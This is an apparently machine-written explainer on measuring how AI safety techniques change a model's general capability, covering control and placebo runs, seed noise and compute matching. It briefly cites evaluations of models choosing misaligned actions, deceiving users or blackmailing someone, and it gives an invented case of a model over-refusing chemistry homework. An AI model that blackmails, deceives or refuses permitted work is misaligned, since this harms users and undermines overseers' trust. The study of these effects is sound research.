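# Measuring what a safety technique does to an AI model's general capability

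## What a capability side effect is

A safety technique is any change to data, training or deployment that the developer of a large language model makes to reduce harmful or unwanted behaviour. Developers may remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, teach it to admit when it is unsure, or put a filter between the model and its users. These changes can also affect the model's other abilities. For example, training a model to refuse requests may make it slightly worse at arithmetic or slightly better at following instructions. A technique's capability side effect is the change in general capability, up or down, that the technique causes compared with the same model built without it.

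A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Post-training is all the later training that turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use benchmarks to measure what the resulting model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, usually the percentage of items the model gets right.

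No single benchmark measures general capability, so evaluators use a set of benchmarks, called a capability suite, to represent it. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) loosely describe general capabilities as things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. The word "typical" matters because no system can be good at every task that can be defined mathematically.

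### With the technique and without it

Written as a formula, the side effect is a difference between two expected scores on the capability suite:

side effect = E[score with the technique] − E[score without the technique]

The E stands for an average over random variation. Two training runs that differ only in their training seed (the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data) score slightly differently, and a model may also answer the same question differently when asked again. If models built with the technique average 61 points and models built without it average 64, the side effect is −3 points. A loss like this is called an alignment tax, or a "safety tax" in some papers.

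A capability side effect is hard to measure because a developer who has trained a model with the technique has not seen the model that would exist without it. The developer must train a second model, the control run, to stand in for it. Many papers avoid this extra training by testing one model before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this practice by defining the safety tax as the drop in reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not drop.

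That subtraction gives the true side effect only if the developer would otherwise have stopped training at that point. Suppose a model scores 60 before safety training and 58 after, but without the safety data the developer would have done the same amount of training on ordinary instruction-following examples. If that training would have lowered the score to 57, because almost any narrow fine-tuning causes a little forgetting, then the safety technique's side effect is a gain of 1 point. If it would have raised the score to 63, the side effect is a loss of 5 points.

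Sun and colleagues use a comparison closer to the one in the formula when they design their own training method. At each training step, they compare a joint update on safety and reasoning data with an update on reasoning data alone. For a small step of size η, including the safety data reduces reasoning performance by roughly −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩, where g_s and g_r are the gradients of the safety and reasoning objectives, which determine the direction in which each objective moves the model's parameters. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is positive and the safety data improves reasoning performance. If they conflict, the safety data reduces it, and the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient. This expression only approximates the effect of one small step, so a developer still needs two complete training runs to measure the total.

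It is worth keeping the sign. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, complains that researchers had measured the tax for years without a mathematical definition, and offers one. Young treats safety and a given capability as directions in the space of a model's internal representations, and sets the tax rate equal to the squared cosine of the angle between them. An angle of 60 degrees and an angle of 120 degrees both give a rate of 0.25. Yet on Young's own equations a push towards safety raises the capability in the first case and lowers it in the second. The rate therefore measures how entangled the two are, which is useful to know, but a developer also wants to know which way the score moved. (The theory assumes that concepts really are encoded as directions, and Young derives its consequences without testing them on a trained model.)

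### Losses, gains and who cares about them

Researchers named the loss of capability, the "alignment tax", before they named the gain. Young traces the idea of an alignment tax to Askell and colleagues (2021), who proposed language assistants as a test bed for alignment research. OpenAI published an early measurement a year later in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which presented InstructGPT.

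The researchers started from GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on example answers written by about 40 contractors, who then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward in a final round of reinforcement learning. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model's outputs to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time (±3 points). But the model trained with RLHF did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short passage), and on French-to-English translation.

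The researchers then mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the lost performance, and raters liked the model's outputs about as much as before. The resulting model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

Whether RLHF made GPT-3 more or less capable depends on the evaluation suite. By the raters' count, classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, against some 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming, so the benchmarks where scores fell covered a small part of actual use. But preference votes measure capability poorly, because raters reward tone, obedience and harmlessness as well as skill. Plain GPT-3 had also received no fine-tuning, so part of the raters' preference for InstructGPT could have come from fine-tuning of any kind. To check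 this for preferences, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. Raters still chose InstructGPT over this model 78% of the time.

Losses matter most to whoever decides whether to ship a technique. Ouyang and colleagues put the worry plainly: developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax, and a tax gives people a reason to use the more capable, unaligned model instead. (Computing cost is a separate item on the bill, and here it was small. The final round of training took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.)

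A safety technique can also increase a model's general capability, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. They compare two models that both score better than model A on a safety metric. Model B has the same general capability as A, while model C is more capable. They consider B the clearer success. A more capable model may avoid some accidents, but it can also do more damage if it is misused or out of control, so C's net effect on safety is uncertain. In one of their examples, a researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, which is ordinary capability work, or by improving its honesty and its calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right). They recommend reporting two measurements for every method, one of the safety goal and one of something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition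 benchmark ImageNet.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, argues that such gains are welcome because competition will push developers towards capable systems whatever safety researchers do. It adds that even companies with little interest in safety adopt techniques that improve their products, and gives RLHF as the example. Hendrycks and Mazeika share the premise that plenty of other people are already advancing capability, but conclude that safety researchers should do the work that nobody else will. Funders who lean towards either view need to know the signed side effect, though they will react to it differently.

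The discussion under the post shows that the measured side effect depends on which model without the technique is used for comparison. The post compares GPT-4 with its merely pretrained version and finds the aligned model far more useful. One commenter replies that the right comparison is a model whose raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness. Such a model would probably be at least as capable as the real one, in which case RLHF as a whole raises capability while its safety component slightly lowers it. Nobody in the exchange had the runs to settle it, but both claims could be true because they are about different control runs. Another commenter warns that even if alignment work makes models more useful on average, it may remain harder to build a safe advanced system than a dangerous one.

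### Correlation across models

Paired runs are expensive and often unpublished, but benchmark scores for dozens of finished models are easy to get. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) systematically used such scores to examine how safety and capability are related. Its purpose was to test whether many safety benchmarks measure general capability under another name, rather than to measure the side effects of a technique. If they do, a company could present a model that is only more capable as a safer one.

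They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as knowledge, common sense and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the benchmark scores on which the models differed most. That sum captured 70.8% of the total variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. They oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer, then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, −100% means the order is reversed, and 0 means there is no tendency either way.

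ETHICS, a test of whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, had a correlation of 82.2% with general capability. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS behaves much like another capability test. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user seems to favour, had a correlation of −66.8%, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The lowest correlation, −87.5%, was for the biosecurity part of WMDP, a set of questions on knowledge useful for weapons, because the more capable models had more of this hazardous knowledge.

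Each of these correlations describes how two scores move together across 26 models that differ in size, training data, developer and much else, so none of them measures the side effect of a safety technique. A correlation is also specific to the benchmark and the set of models tested, and it can change when that set changes. Ren and colleagues suggest this happened with ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky reasoning questions, which may have measured something distinct in earlier models but now tracks overall performance.

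The Brier score, which researchers use to measure calibration, is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model states and what turns out to be true. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, which makes it a bad way to rank models by calibration. Ren and colleagues grant that it may isolate calibration well when comparing techniques on the same model. But they don't trust researchers to limit it to that use, because some people will improve their scores on a popular metric by any means available, so they ask for benchmarks designed to control for capability. This seems right for public rankings, but it doesn't remove the need for a control run.

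### Two invented cases

Take five models and two safety tests, one of moral knowledge and one of refusing harmful requests. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Capability | Moral-knowledge test | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 62 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| 3 | 60 | 45 | 55 |
| 4 | 70 | 65 | 66 |
| 5 | 80 | 75 | 51 |

The five models rank nearly the same on capability and moral knowledge. Only models 2 and 3 swap places, so the Spearman correlation is 0.9. If the developer of model 3 rebuilds it with a technique that teaches it to notice moral considerations, and its moral-knowledge score rises from 45 to 57 while its capability score stays at 60, the capability side effect is 60 − 60 = 0, even though the two scores are correlated across models. If all five developers use the technique with the same result, every moral-knowledge score rises by 12, the models' order doesn't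 change, and the correlation is still 0.9.

Scores on the refusal test have zero correlation with capability across the five models. The developer of model 3 tries a technique that makes the model refuse any request that looks doubtful. The model's refusal score rises from 55 to 75, but its capability score falls from 60 to 50 because it now also refuses chemistry homework and questions about computer security. The capability side effect is therefore −10 points. If the technique were applied to all five models with the same effect, each would lose ten points of capability and the correlation would still be zero.

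Comparing models that use a technique with models that don't can even make a technique that lowers capability appear to raise it. Suppose the refusal technique lowers every model's score by 10 points, and only the developers of models 4 and 5, the two strongest, adopt it. Their models drop to 60 and 70, an average of 65, while models 1 to 3, without it, average 50. The public scores show a 15-point advantage for the models with the technique because those models were stronger to begin with.

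### What a research funder can learn from each

A funder should ask how strongly a safety benchmark correlates with capability before paying for it, or before accepting a claim that this year's model is safer because its ETHICS score rose. The correlation for ETHICS is 82.2%, so that score would probably have risen with a bigger model anyway. Ren and colleagues advise funding problems that scale will not fix. A low correlation does not by itself show that a benchmark measures safety, since a benchmark can be unrelated to both capability and safety.

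The correlation doesn't show whether a particular technique reduces capability. The WMDP figure of −87.5% arises because stronger models know more about nearly everything. It doesn't show that removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model must make it weaker overall. The only way to find out whether one model can lose that knowledge and keep the rest is to compare a run with the removal to a run without it.

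Paired runs measure the change in capability for only one technique, on one model, with one suite. They don't show whether the safety score measures anything worth having, or whether the next generation of models would have reached the same score without the technique. If a grant proposal reports that a method adds 8 points on ETHICS, the funder should ask how capability changed in the same pair of runs. If capability also rose, the result resembles model C in the example from Hendrycks and Mazeika, and some of the 8 points may just reflect a more capable model. If capability held steady, within a usefully small margin of error, the benchmark's high correlation with capability is no reason to reject the proposal.

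## Training with and without the technique

A control run should differ from the treated run only in leaving out the technique. This is hard to arrange because most techniques change several things at once. Suppose a developer adds a stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining, in which the model trains on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of machine-written documents about AI systems that behave well. This gives the model more training overall, more machine-written prose, more text about AI, and a favourable picture of how AI systems act. Any of these could change its test scores.

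The developer can compare the finished model with four others. In this invented case the treated model scores 59.

| Compared with | Score | Treated minus control | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from just before the stage | 46 | +13 | All training since then, including ordinary post-training |
| Run that skips the stage | 60 | −1 | Adopting the technique |
| Placebo run, with neutral documents | 58 | +1 | The content of the documents |
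| Run with opposite content | 57 | +2 | The stance the documents take |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, so the developer already has it at no extra cost. But this checkpoint has not yet learned to follow instructions, and most of the 13 points come from post-training. The comparison makes sense only when the technique is the last stage of training, and even then it has the weakness of any before-and-after test.

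A developer deciding whether to ship needs a comparison with the run that skips the stage and gets the same post-training. The comparison shows the total capability lost by adopting the technique, which is one point here, but not where the loss comes from.

A placebo run receives the same amount and form of extra training, with neutral content in place of the safety content. In the example, it scores two points below the run that skips the stage. So the extra training itself causes the drop, and using safety documents instead of neutral ones recovers one point. Without the placebo run, the developer might have dropped the documents when the better remedy was to lower the learning rate or mix in some ordinary text.

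Documents about badly behaved AI systems make the opposite-content run. With all the scores in hand, the developer can split the one-point loss into three parts:

−1 = (58 − 60) + ((59 + 57)/2 − 58) + (59 − 57)/2 = −2 + 0 + 1

This analysis splits the change in score into the effects of the extra training, the documents' topic and their stance. It assumes that favourable and unfavourable documents change the score by equal amounts in opposite directions, which may well be false.

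*Form, Not Content?* (2026) studied whether small coding models can learn to repair their own errors. It fine-tuned models on 1,964 pairs of tasks and errors, and made a placebo by shuffling the pairs so that each task came with the wrong error. The training objective, amount of data and optimisation settings stayed the same. For refusal training, a comparable placebo might be the same number of harmless questions with ordinary answers of similar length.

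Neutral text can also have its own effects: mathematical text, for example, might improve the model's arithmetic and so make the safety technique appear to reduce capability. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of one partly trained model with about a billion parameters and trained each on a further 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: web text, differently filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, prose about how AI should behave, or safety text made of harmful requests, unsafe drafts and critiques. After identical instruction training, the six models scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and capability, so the choice of neutral text mattered little for a model this size and a training stage this short. The comparison was imperfect because the safety text had only 219 million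 unique tokens, so the model trained on it 2.3 times. The copies' refusal behavior also diverged once the next training stage began, which is a reason to compare finished models as well.

### Pretraining with documents about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models behave worse because their training text contains so many accounts of AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which added longer and better documents. A full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly $35,000 at their assumed price of $1.75 per GPU-hour.

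The control model, Unfiltered, was trained on the ordinary data. For the Filtered model, documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, 9.3% of the pretraining text, were replaced with repeats of the remaining documents. The other two models were trained on the ordinary data plus roughly 1% machine-written documents about AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. The AI took the harmful option in one model's documents and the aligned option in the other's.

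The researchers then asked the models what an AI assistant would do in thousands of similar dilemmas. On the questions for which the researchers had written documents, the control model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the Filtered model, 51% for the model trained on misaligned documents, and 9% for the one trained on aligned documents.

The capability tests came after post-training, which was the same for every model. It used about 2.15 million example conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The seven benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC Easy), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), physical common sense (PIQA), instruction following (IFEval), recall of obscure facts (PopQA) and manipulating letters within words (CUTE). The table gives the published scores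 as percentages, with averages recomputed from them.

| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49.3 |
| Filtered | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 61 | 10 | 28 | 47.9 |
| Misaligned documents | 51 | 80 | 37 | 54 | 65 | 9 | 26 | 46.0 |
| Aligned documents | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 44.7 |
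| Filtered, plus aligned documents | 53 | 84 | 24 | 66 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 46.7 |

Tice and colleagues report a loss of at most 4 points, which they call minimal. They subtracted averages already rounded to 49 and 45; the individual scores give a loss of about 4.6. The loss also varies by benchmark. With the aligned documents, the model scored 11 points lower on both ARC Easy and PIQA, but no lower on IFEval. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing would score 50.

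The model trained with misaligned documents also scored lower, by 3.3 points on average, and its drop on PIQA was nearly the same. Most of the loss may therefore have little to do with describing AI systems favourably. The researchers suggest that adding any documents of this kind to a carefully tuned data mix could have caused it, but they did not train a model with neutral documents to check.

Tice and colleagues also trained versions, with less compute, that saw the aligned documents only late in training, either during midtraining or in a final billion tokens after midtraining. These versions share their pretraining with the control model, so they differ from it in fewer accidental ways. Each lost about 2 points on average.

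### What neutral documents would have settled

OpenAI tried the same dataset on a stronger model in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a research post from March 2026. The three runs started from a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One run trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, with no safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

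The finished models trained with and without the stage did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, or on CodeForces programming problems. This is direct evidence about how adding the stage affects capability, but it covers only two capability tests and one run per condition.

The alignment results show why the choice of control run matters. On multiple-choice dilemmas like those in the documents, the model trained on aligned documents scored best and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The researchers then ran seven chat evaluations that were less like the training text, including deception in real ChatGPT conversations and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The two models scored about the same on five of these. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, while the one trained on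 misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both equalled or beat the model trained without the documents on every chat evaluation. On tests where the models worked as agents, the three averages did not differ significantly.

If documents about treacherous AI systems improve chat behaviour as much as documents about trustworthy ones, the documents' stance towards AI cannot be the main cause. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets made alignment more salient to the model. But both runs also used 340 million more tokens than the baseline, all from machine-written articles, lectures and film plots. Either the topic or the extra training could explain the improvement.

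A fourth run on neutral documents would have separated these explanations. The researchers could have used the same models to write the same kinds of documents, at the same length, about bridge engineering or the history of tea. The extra training would explain the gain if this run matched the other two on the chat evaluations, and the topic would explain it if the run stayed at the baseline. Training on documents about AI systems doing routine work, such as forecasting the weather, would also separate the effect of AI as a subject from the effect of moral choices about AI.

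The same run would have made the capability result more informative. Finding no difference from the baseline could mean that the documents had no effect, or that the extra training lowered the score by two points and the content raised it by two. In the second case, the developer would have something to improve.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) includes a control run. The models in the study choose ships for trading voyages. Some trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-rule charter, some on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control group on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. In one experiment, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples that demonstrated five of the seven rules. The control models followed those five rules as fully as the charter-trained ones, so fine-tuning alone was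 enough to teach them. On the two rules without demonstrations, compliance was 19% for the control version of GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, and 53% for the charter-trained version. The charter documents therefore account for 34 percentage points of compliance, but without the control, a researcher might have attributed all 53 to them.

Even this placebo was imperfect. The unrelated text came from an ordinary training mix, while a model had written the charter documents on request, so the two differed in form as well as content. In one later experiment, the control also received only 50 million tokens, compared with 190 million for the charter training. The experiments measured the models' behavior rather than their capability, though a study of capability could use the same design.

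### Adding to a bare pipeline, removing from a full one

A developer also has to decide what else the two runs should contain. The developer can add the technique to a bare pipeline with no other safety work, or remove it from the full pipeline that produces the shipped model. The two comparisons can give different results, as in the invented capability scores below for refusal training and for filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

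| | No refusal training | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 64 | 61 |
| Filtering | 62 | 61 |

Adding refusal training to the bare pipeline lowers the score from 64 to 61. Removing it from the full pipeline raises the score from 61 to 62, so its effect there is a drop of only 1 point. The difference between these two effects is the interaction, here (61 − 62) − (61 − 64) = +2. It could arise because filtering has already removed some chemistry knowledge, and refusing questions the model would get wrong anyway doesn't lower the score further. The average of the two effects, a 2-point drop, doesn't describe either pipeline accurately.

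Techniques can also increase each other's effect on capability. If the bottom-right score were 55, the two techniques together would lower the score by 9 points, though separately they lower it by 3 and 2. Removing refusal training from the full pipeline would then recover 7 points, and removing filtering would recover 6. If a different team owned each technique, the losses attributed to the two teams would add up to 13 points, more than the 9 lost by the whole pipeline.

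For a decision about a real product, the right comparison is between models trained with and without the technique in the product's own training pipeline. A bare pipeline, with no other safety training, is easier for other researchers to reproduce, but its results may not carry over to a model that has such training.

The last row of the table from Tice and colleagues completes a two-by-two comparison of filtering and aligned documents. Training on aligned documents lowered scores by an average of 4.6 points without filtering and 1.1 points with it, an apparent interaction of +3.4. The pattern varies by benchmark. In the filtered pair, the losses on ARC Easy and PIQA nearly disappear, but the loss on GSM8K grows from 5 points to 11. With one run in each cell, the apparent protective effect of filtering could easily be chance.

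Testing every combination of techniques in a pipeline soon becomes impractical, since five techniques already make 32 combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tests five changes to the architecture and optimiser of a model with about 51 million parameters, using 16 of the 32 combinations and two training seeds for each. The combinations are chosen so that every change is on in half the runs and every pair of changes is balanced. Testing only half the combinations causes aliasing, which means the design can't separate the interaction between two changes from the joint interaction of the other three. Repeating the runs doesn't fix this, so the experimenter has to assume that the more complicated interactions are small.

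One of the changes, a gate on the model's attention layers, reduced prediction loss by 0.019 nats (the unit of that loss) when Sengupta added it alone to the baseline. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it increased loss by 0.0018 nats, which is within the noise. The largest improvements, up to 0.098 nats, were mostly additive, but some interactions altered another change's benefit by about 0.024 nats. None of these changes is a safety technique. However, many capability side effects are small, and an interaction can outweigh them even if it would barely matter beside a large effect.

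### Noise from the training seed

Let s be the standard deviation of scores across training seeds, and suppose the developer trains k seeds for each arm (the group of runs with the technique, or the group without it). The average of one arm has variance s²/k. Subtracting two independent averages adds their variances, so the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(s²/k + s²/k) = s√(2/k)

To use the formula, a developer needs a value for s. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random initial weights. The table uses s from their finished models and shows, in percentage points, s and the 95% margin, 1.96 × SE, for one, three and ten seeds per arm.

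| Benchmark | s | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | ±0.3 | ±0.2 | ±0.1 |
| PIQA | 0.39 | ±1.1 | ±0.6 | ±0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.87 | ±2.4 | ±1.4 | ±0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.75 | ±4.9 | ±2.8 | ±1.5 |

Suppose a technique appears to cost 2 points on ARC-Challenge. With one run per arm, SE = 0.87 × √2 = 1.23, and the margin of ±2.4 easily includes zero. With three, SE = 0.71 and the loss stands clear of the ±1.4 margin. If the developer has to estimate s from those same six runs, however, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78 to allow for the uncertainty in s. The margin becomes ±2.0, and the result is borderline again. For HumanEval, getting the margin down to ±1 point would take 24 runs in each arm. (All of this leaves aside the separate error from having a limited number of test questions.)

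These values of s may be too low for other experiments, since Madaan and colleagues kept the order of the training data fixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) varied both the initial weights and the composition of the data batches across ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across runs, but two of the ten 410-million-parameter models were outliers whose loss had spiked during training. A developer with one run per arm could get such an outlier and be unable to recognize it from the final score alone.

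Fine-tuning can be even less stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses repeated runs with new seeds as its control condition, and the variation between those runs was roughly twice the error usually quoted. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels corrupted. The run with one seed showed no loss, another lost 11%, and a third collapsed. This case is extreme, but it shows that a treatment can change the spread of the scores as well as their average. If k treated runs have standard deviation s₁ and k control runs have s₀, the standard error of the difference in means is √((s₁² + s₀²)/k). Repeating only the control runs would not reveal instability caused by the treatment.

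Tice and colleagues had one run per model, and say the cost of pretraining kept them from measuring the variation between runs. Their 11-point loss on PIQA would be about 20 standard errors if s were 0.39, but that value comes from models without post-training, and the scores in their study look much noisier. Across the eleven models they trained and tested, including the late-training versions, PIQA scores range from 54 to 69, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between the models. If all of it were noise, the standard error for a single pair would be about 7 points, and an 11-point loss could plausibly be due to chance.

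Comparing many models with a single control run adds another risk: if the control scores high by chance, all the other models look worse than they are. The Unfiltered model, which is the control, has the highest average of the eleven. Every change to the data may have hurt capability, or the control may have scored high by chance. If none of the changes had any effect, the control would still come first about one time in eleven.

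### When there is money for only one run per arm

Decisions based on single runs go wrong fairly often. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study of 693 runs of unchanged training code, which estimated that a one-seed check would wrongly pass about one in seven useless changes. That estimate applies to one benchmark of training speed and its threshold. A developer who can afford only one pair of full runs can still do several things to judge how much of the difference between them might be noise.

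One way to estimate s is to repeat the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) ran the last 10% of training three times for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using different data each time. The three resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tasks, though their ARC Easy scores ranged from 73.8 to 75.1. The two extra endings required a fifth as much training as a full run. Because the three runs share the first 90% of training, this method misses differences that would arise there, so the resulting s is likely to be too small.

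A developer can gauge the variation between runs without extra training by comparing scores across the last several checkpoints of each run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the spread of scores among one run's final checkpoints closely tracked the variation between runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Averaging results over checkpoints also made predictions from small models more reliable. But a high correlation doesn't mean the two spreads are equal, and because the checkpoints all come from the same run, averaging them won't correct for a run that was unlucky from the start.

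A developer may also repeat one configuration and use its s for the others. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a spread of about 0.4 points over three seeds for the main medical score of a 7-billion-parameter model, and single runs for every other configuration. This s is reliable only to the extent that the runs are similar. If several techniques share one control, repeating the control first makes sense because it improves every comparison. With three control runs and one treated run, the standard error is s√(1 + 1/3), or 1.15s, compared with 1.41s for a single pair.

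Using the same seeds in both arms can also help. Sengupta gave all configurations that shared a seed identical batches of data. If scores from matched seeds have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference between the arms falls to s√(2(1 − ρ)/k). But a technique that changes the training data makes the runs diverge early, which may leave little correlation.

Applying the technique late and repeating everything from that point on often takes the least compute. The last version that Tice and colleagues trained added a billion tokens to a base model already trained on 550 billion, so repeating that stage many times would take less compute than one new pretraining run. Their DPO stage took five hours on six chips. Repeating all of post-training several times on both the Unfiltered model and the model with aligned documents would show whether the 11-point gap on PIQA depends on the post-training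 seed. If the gap persisted, it would have to come from a difference between the base models, caused by either the documents or random variation in pretraining. Separating those two causes would take at least one more pretraining run of 20,000 hours.

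## Giving both runs the same resources

If a filter removes a tenth of a 100-billion-token dataset and each run makes one pass through its data, the control run trains on 100 billion tokens and the treated run on 90 billion. The treated model may score lower because it lacks the removed topics or because it had less training, and an unmatched comparison includes both in the filter's measured effect. The same error can also make a technique look better than it is. A method that adds safety documents gives its model extra training, which is one reason to have a placebo run.

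Matching the two runs on one resource often makes them differ on another. If the developer repeats some of the remaining documents to get back to 100 billion tokens, both runs use the same number of tokens, but the treated run uses fewer distinct documents. Which resource to match depends on the decision the developer has to make.

| Resource held equal | How to arrange it for the filter | What the comparison measures |
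|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Give both runs the same number of updates | Adding the technique to an existing schedule |
| Tokens | Repeat some of the remaining documents | Losing this text while the amount of training stays the same |
| Unique data | Add new documents, or remove a random tenth from the control run too | Losing this text rather than any other text |
| Total FLOPs | Shorten the treated run to pay for the filter | The better model for a fixed computing budget |
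| Tuning | Try the same number of settings for both runs | The technique, apart from settings that happen to suit one run |
| Computation per answer | Set the same limit for both finished models | What users get for the same running cost |

Matching two runs by steps also matches them by tokens if every update uses the same number of tokens. The two measures differ when a technique lengthens the training examples or excludes some tokens from the training signal. Two runs are compute-matched when they use the same total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). That total should include the compute used by the technique itself, such as for running a filter or writing synthetic documents.

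The right control run also depends on how much text the developer has. A developer with more good text than it can train on will replace the removed documents with new ones, but one that already uses all the good text it can find has to repeat documents or train for less time. Its control run should reflect that.

### Equal tokens after filtering

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained the models they compared on the same number of tokens. They wanted to release a model that anyone could download and modify, but that lacked knowledge useful for biological weapons. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of a richer mix, the same amounts that Tice and colleagues used. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of 6,178 specialist terms, which removed 8.42%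 of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second.

The filtered runs then went slightly past one epoch (one full pass through the data), so every model trained on 550 billion tokens. If the removed documents were of average length, the filtered model had about 458 billion different tokens of web text and trained on about 42 billion of them twice. All the runs used the same learning rate, batch size and schedule. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated capability on MMLU without its biology subjects, PIQA, HellaSwag, or LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

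The filtered model trained on less biology text and repeated some of the remaining text, so this result combines two effects that could cancel out. A control run with a random 8.42% of documents removed would have shown the effect of repetition alone.

The filter also used computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the most computationally intensive version, which added a classifier to the list of terms, used 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model. A lighter version used 0.61%. Half of the computation in the heavier version went to having a language model write extra examples for the classifier, a step that a developer doesn't need to repeat for the next model.

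These percentages depend on how one counts. Training usually takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, but this setup took 8.32, mainly because it recomputed intermediate results to save memory. Against the usual count, the same filter would come to about 1.2%. Measured in chip time, the filter added 18%, because the filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. The chips probably sat idle for much of the filtering run, since the search for terms ran on ordinary processors, which the FLOP count excludes, but a developer who rents the whole cluster still pays for idle chips.

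### From a difference in loss to a difference in computation

The effect of a technique on pretraining often shows up first as a slightly higher prediction loss. A rise from 2.700 to 2.703 means little to most readers, but the developer can convert it into the extra computation needed to undo it. The conversion relies on a regularity that researchers have found across many series of models. As training computation C grows, with model size and data growing together, loss falls roughly as a power law:

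L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much computation the developer uses, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the reducible loss. The developer estimates A, b and E by training control models of several sizes.

Suppose the treated run's reducible loss is higher than the control run's by a fraction r at every level of computation, with the same E and b. The treated run then needs S times as much computation to reach the control run's loss, where

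(1 + r) × A × (S × C)^(−b) = A × C^(−b)

Dividing both sides by A × C^(−b) gives (1 + r) × S^(−b) = 1, and therefore

S = (1 + r)^(1/b)

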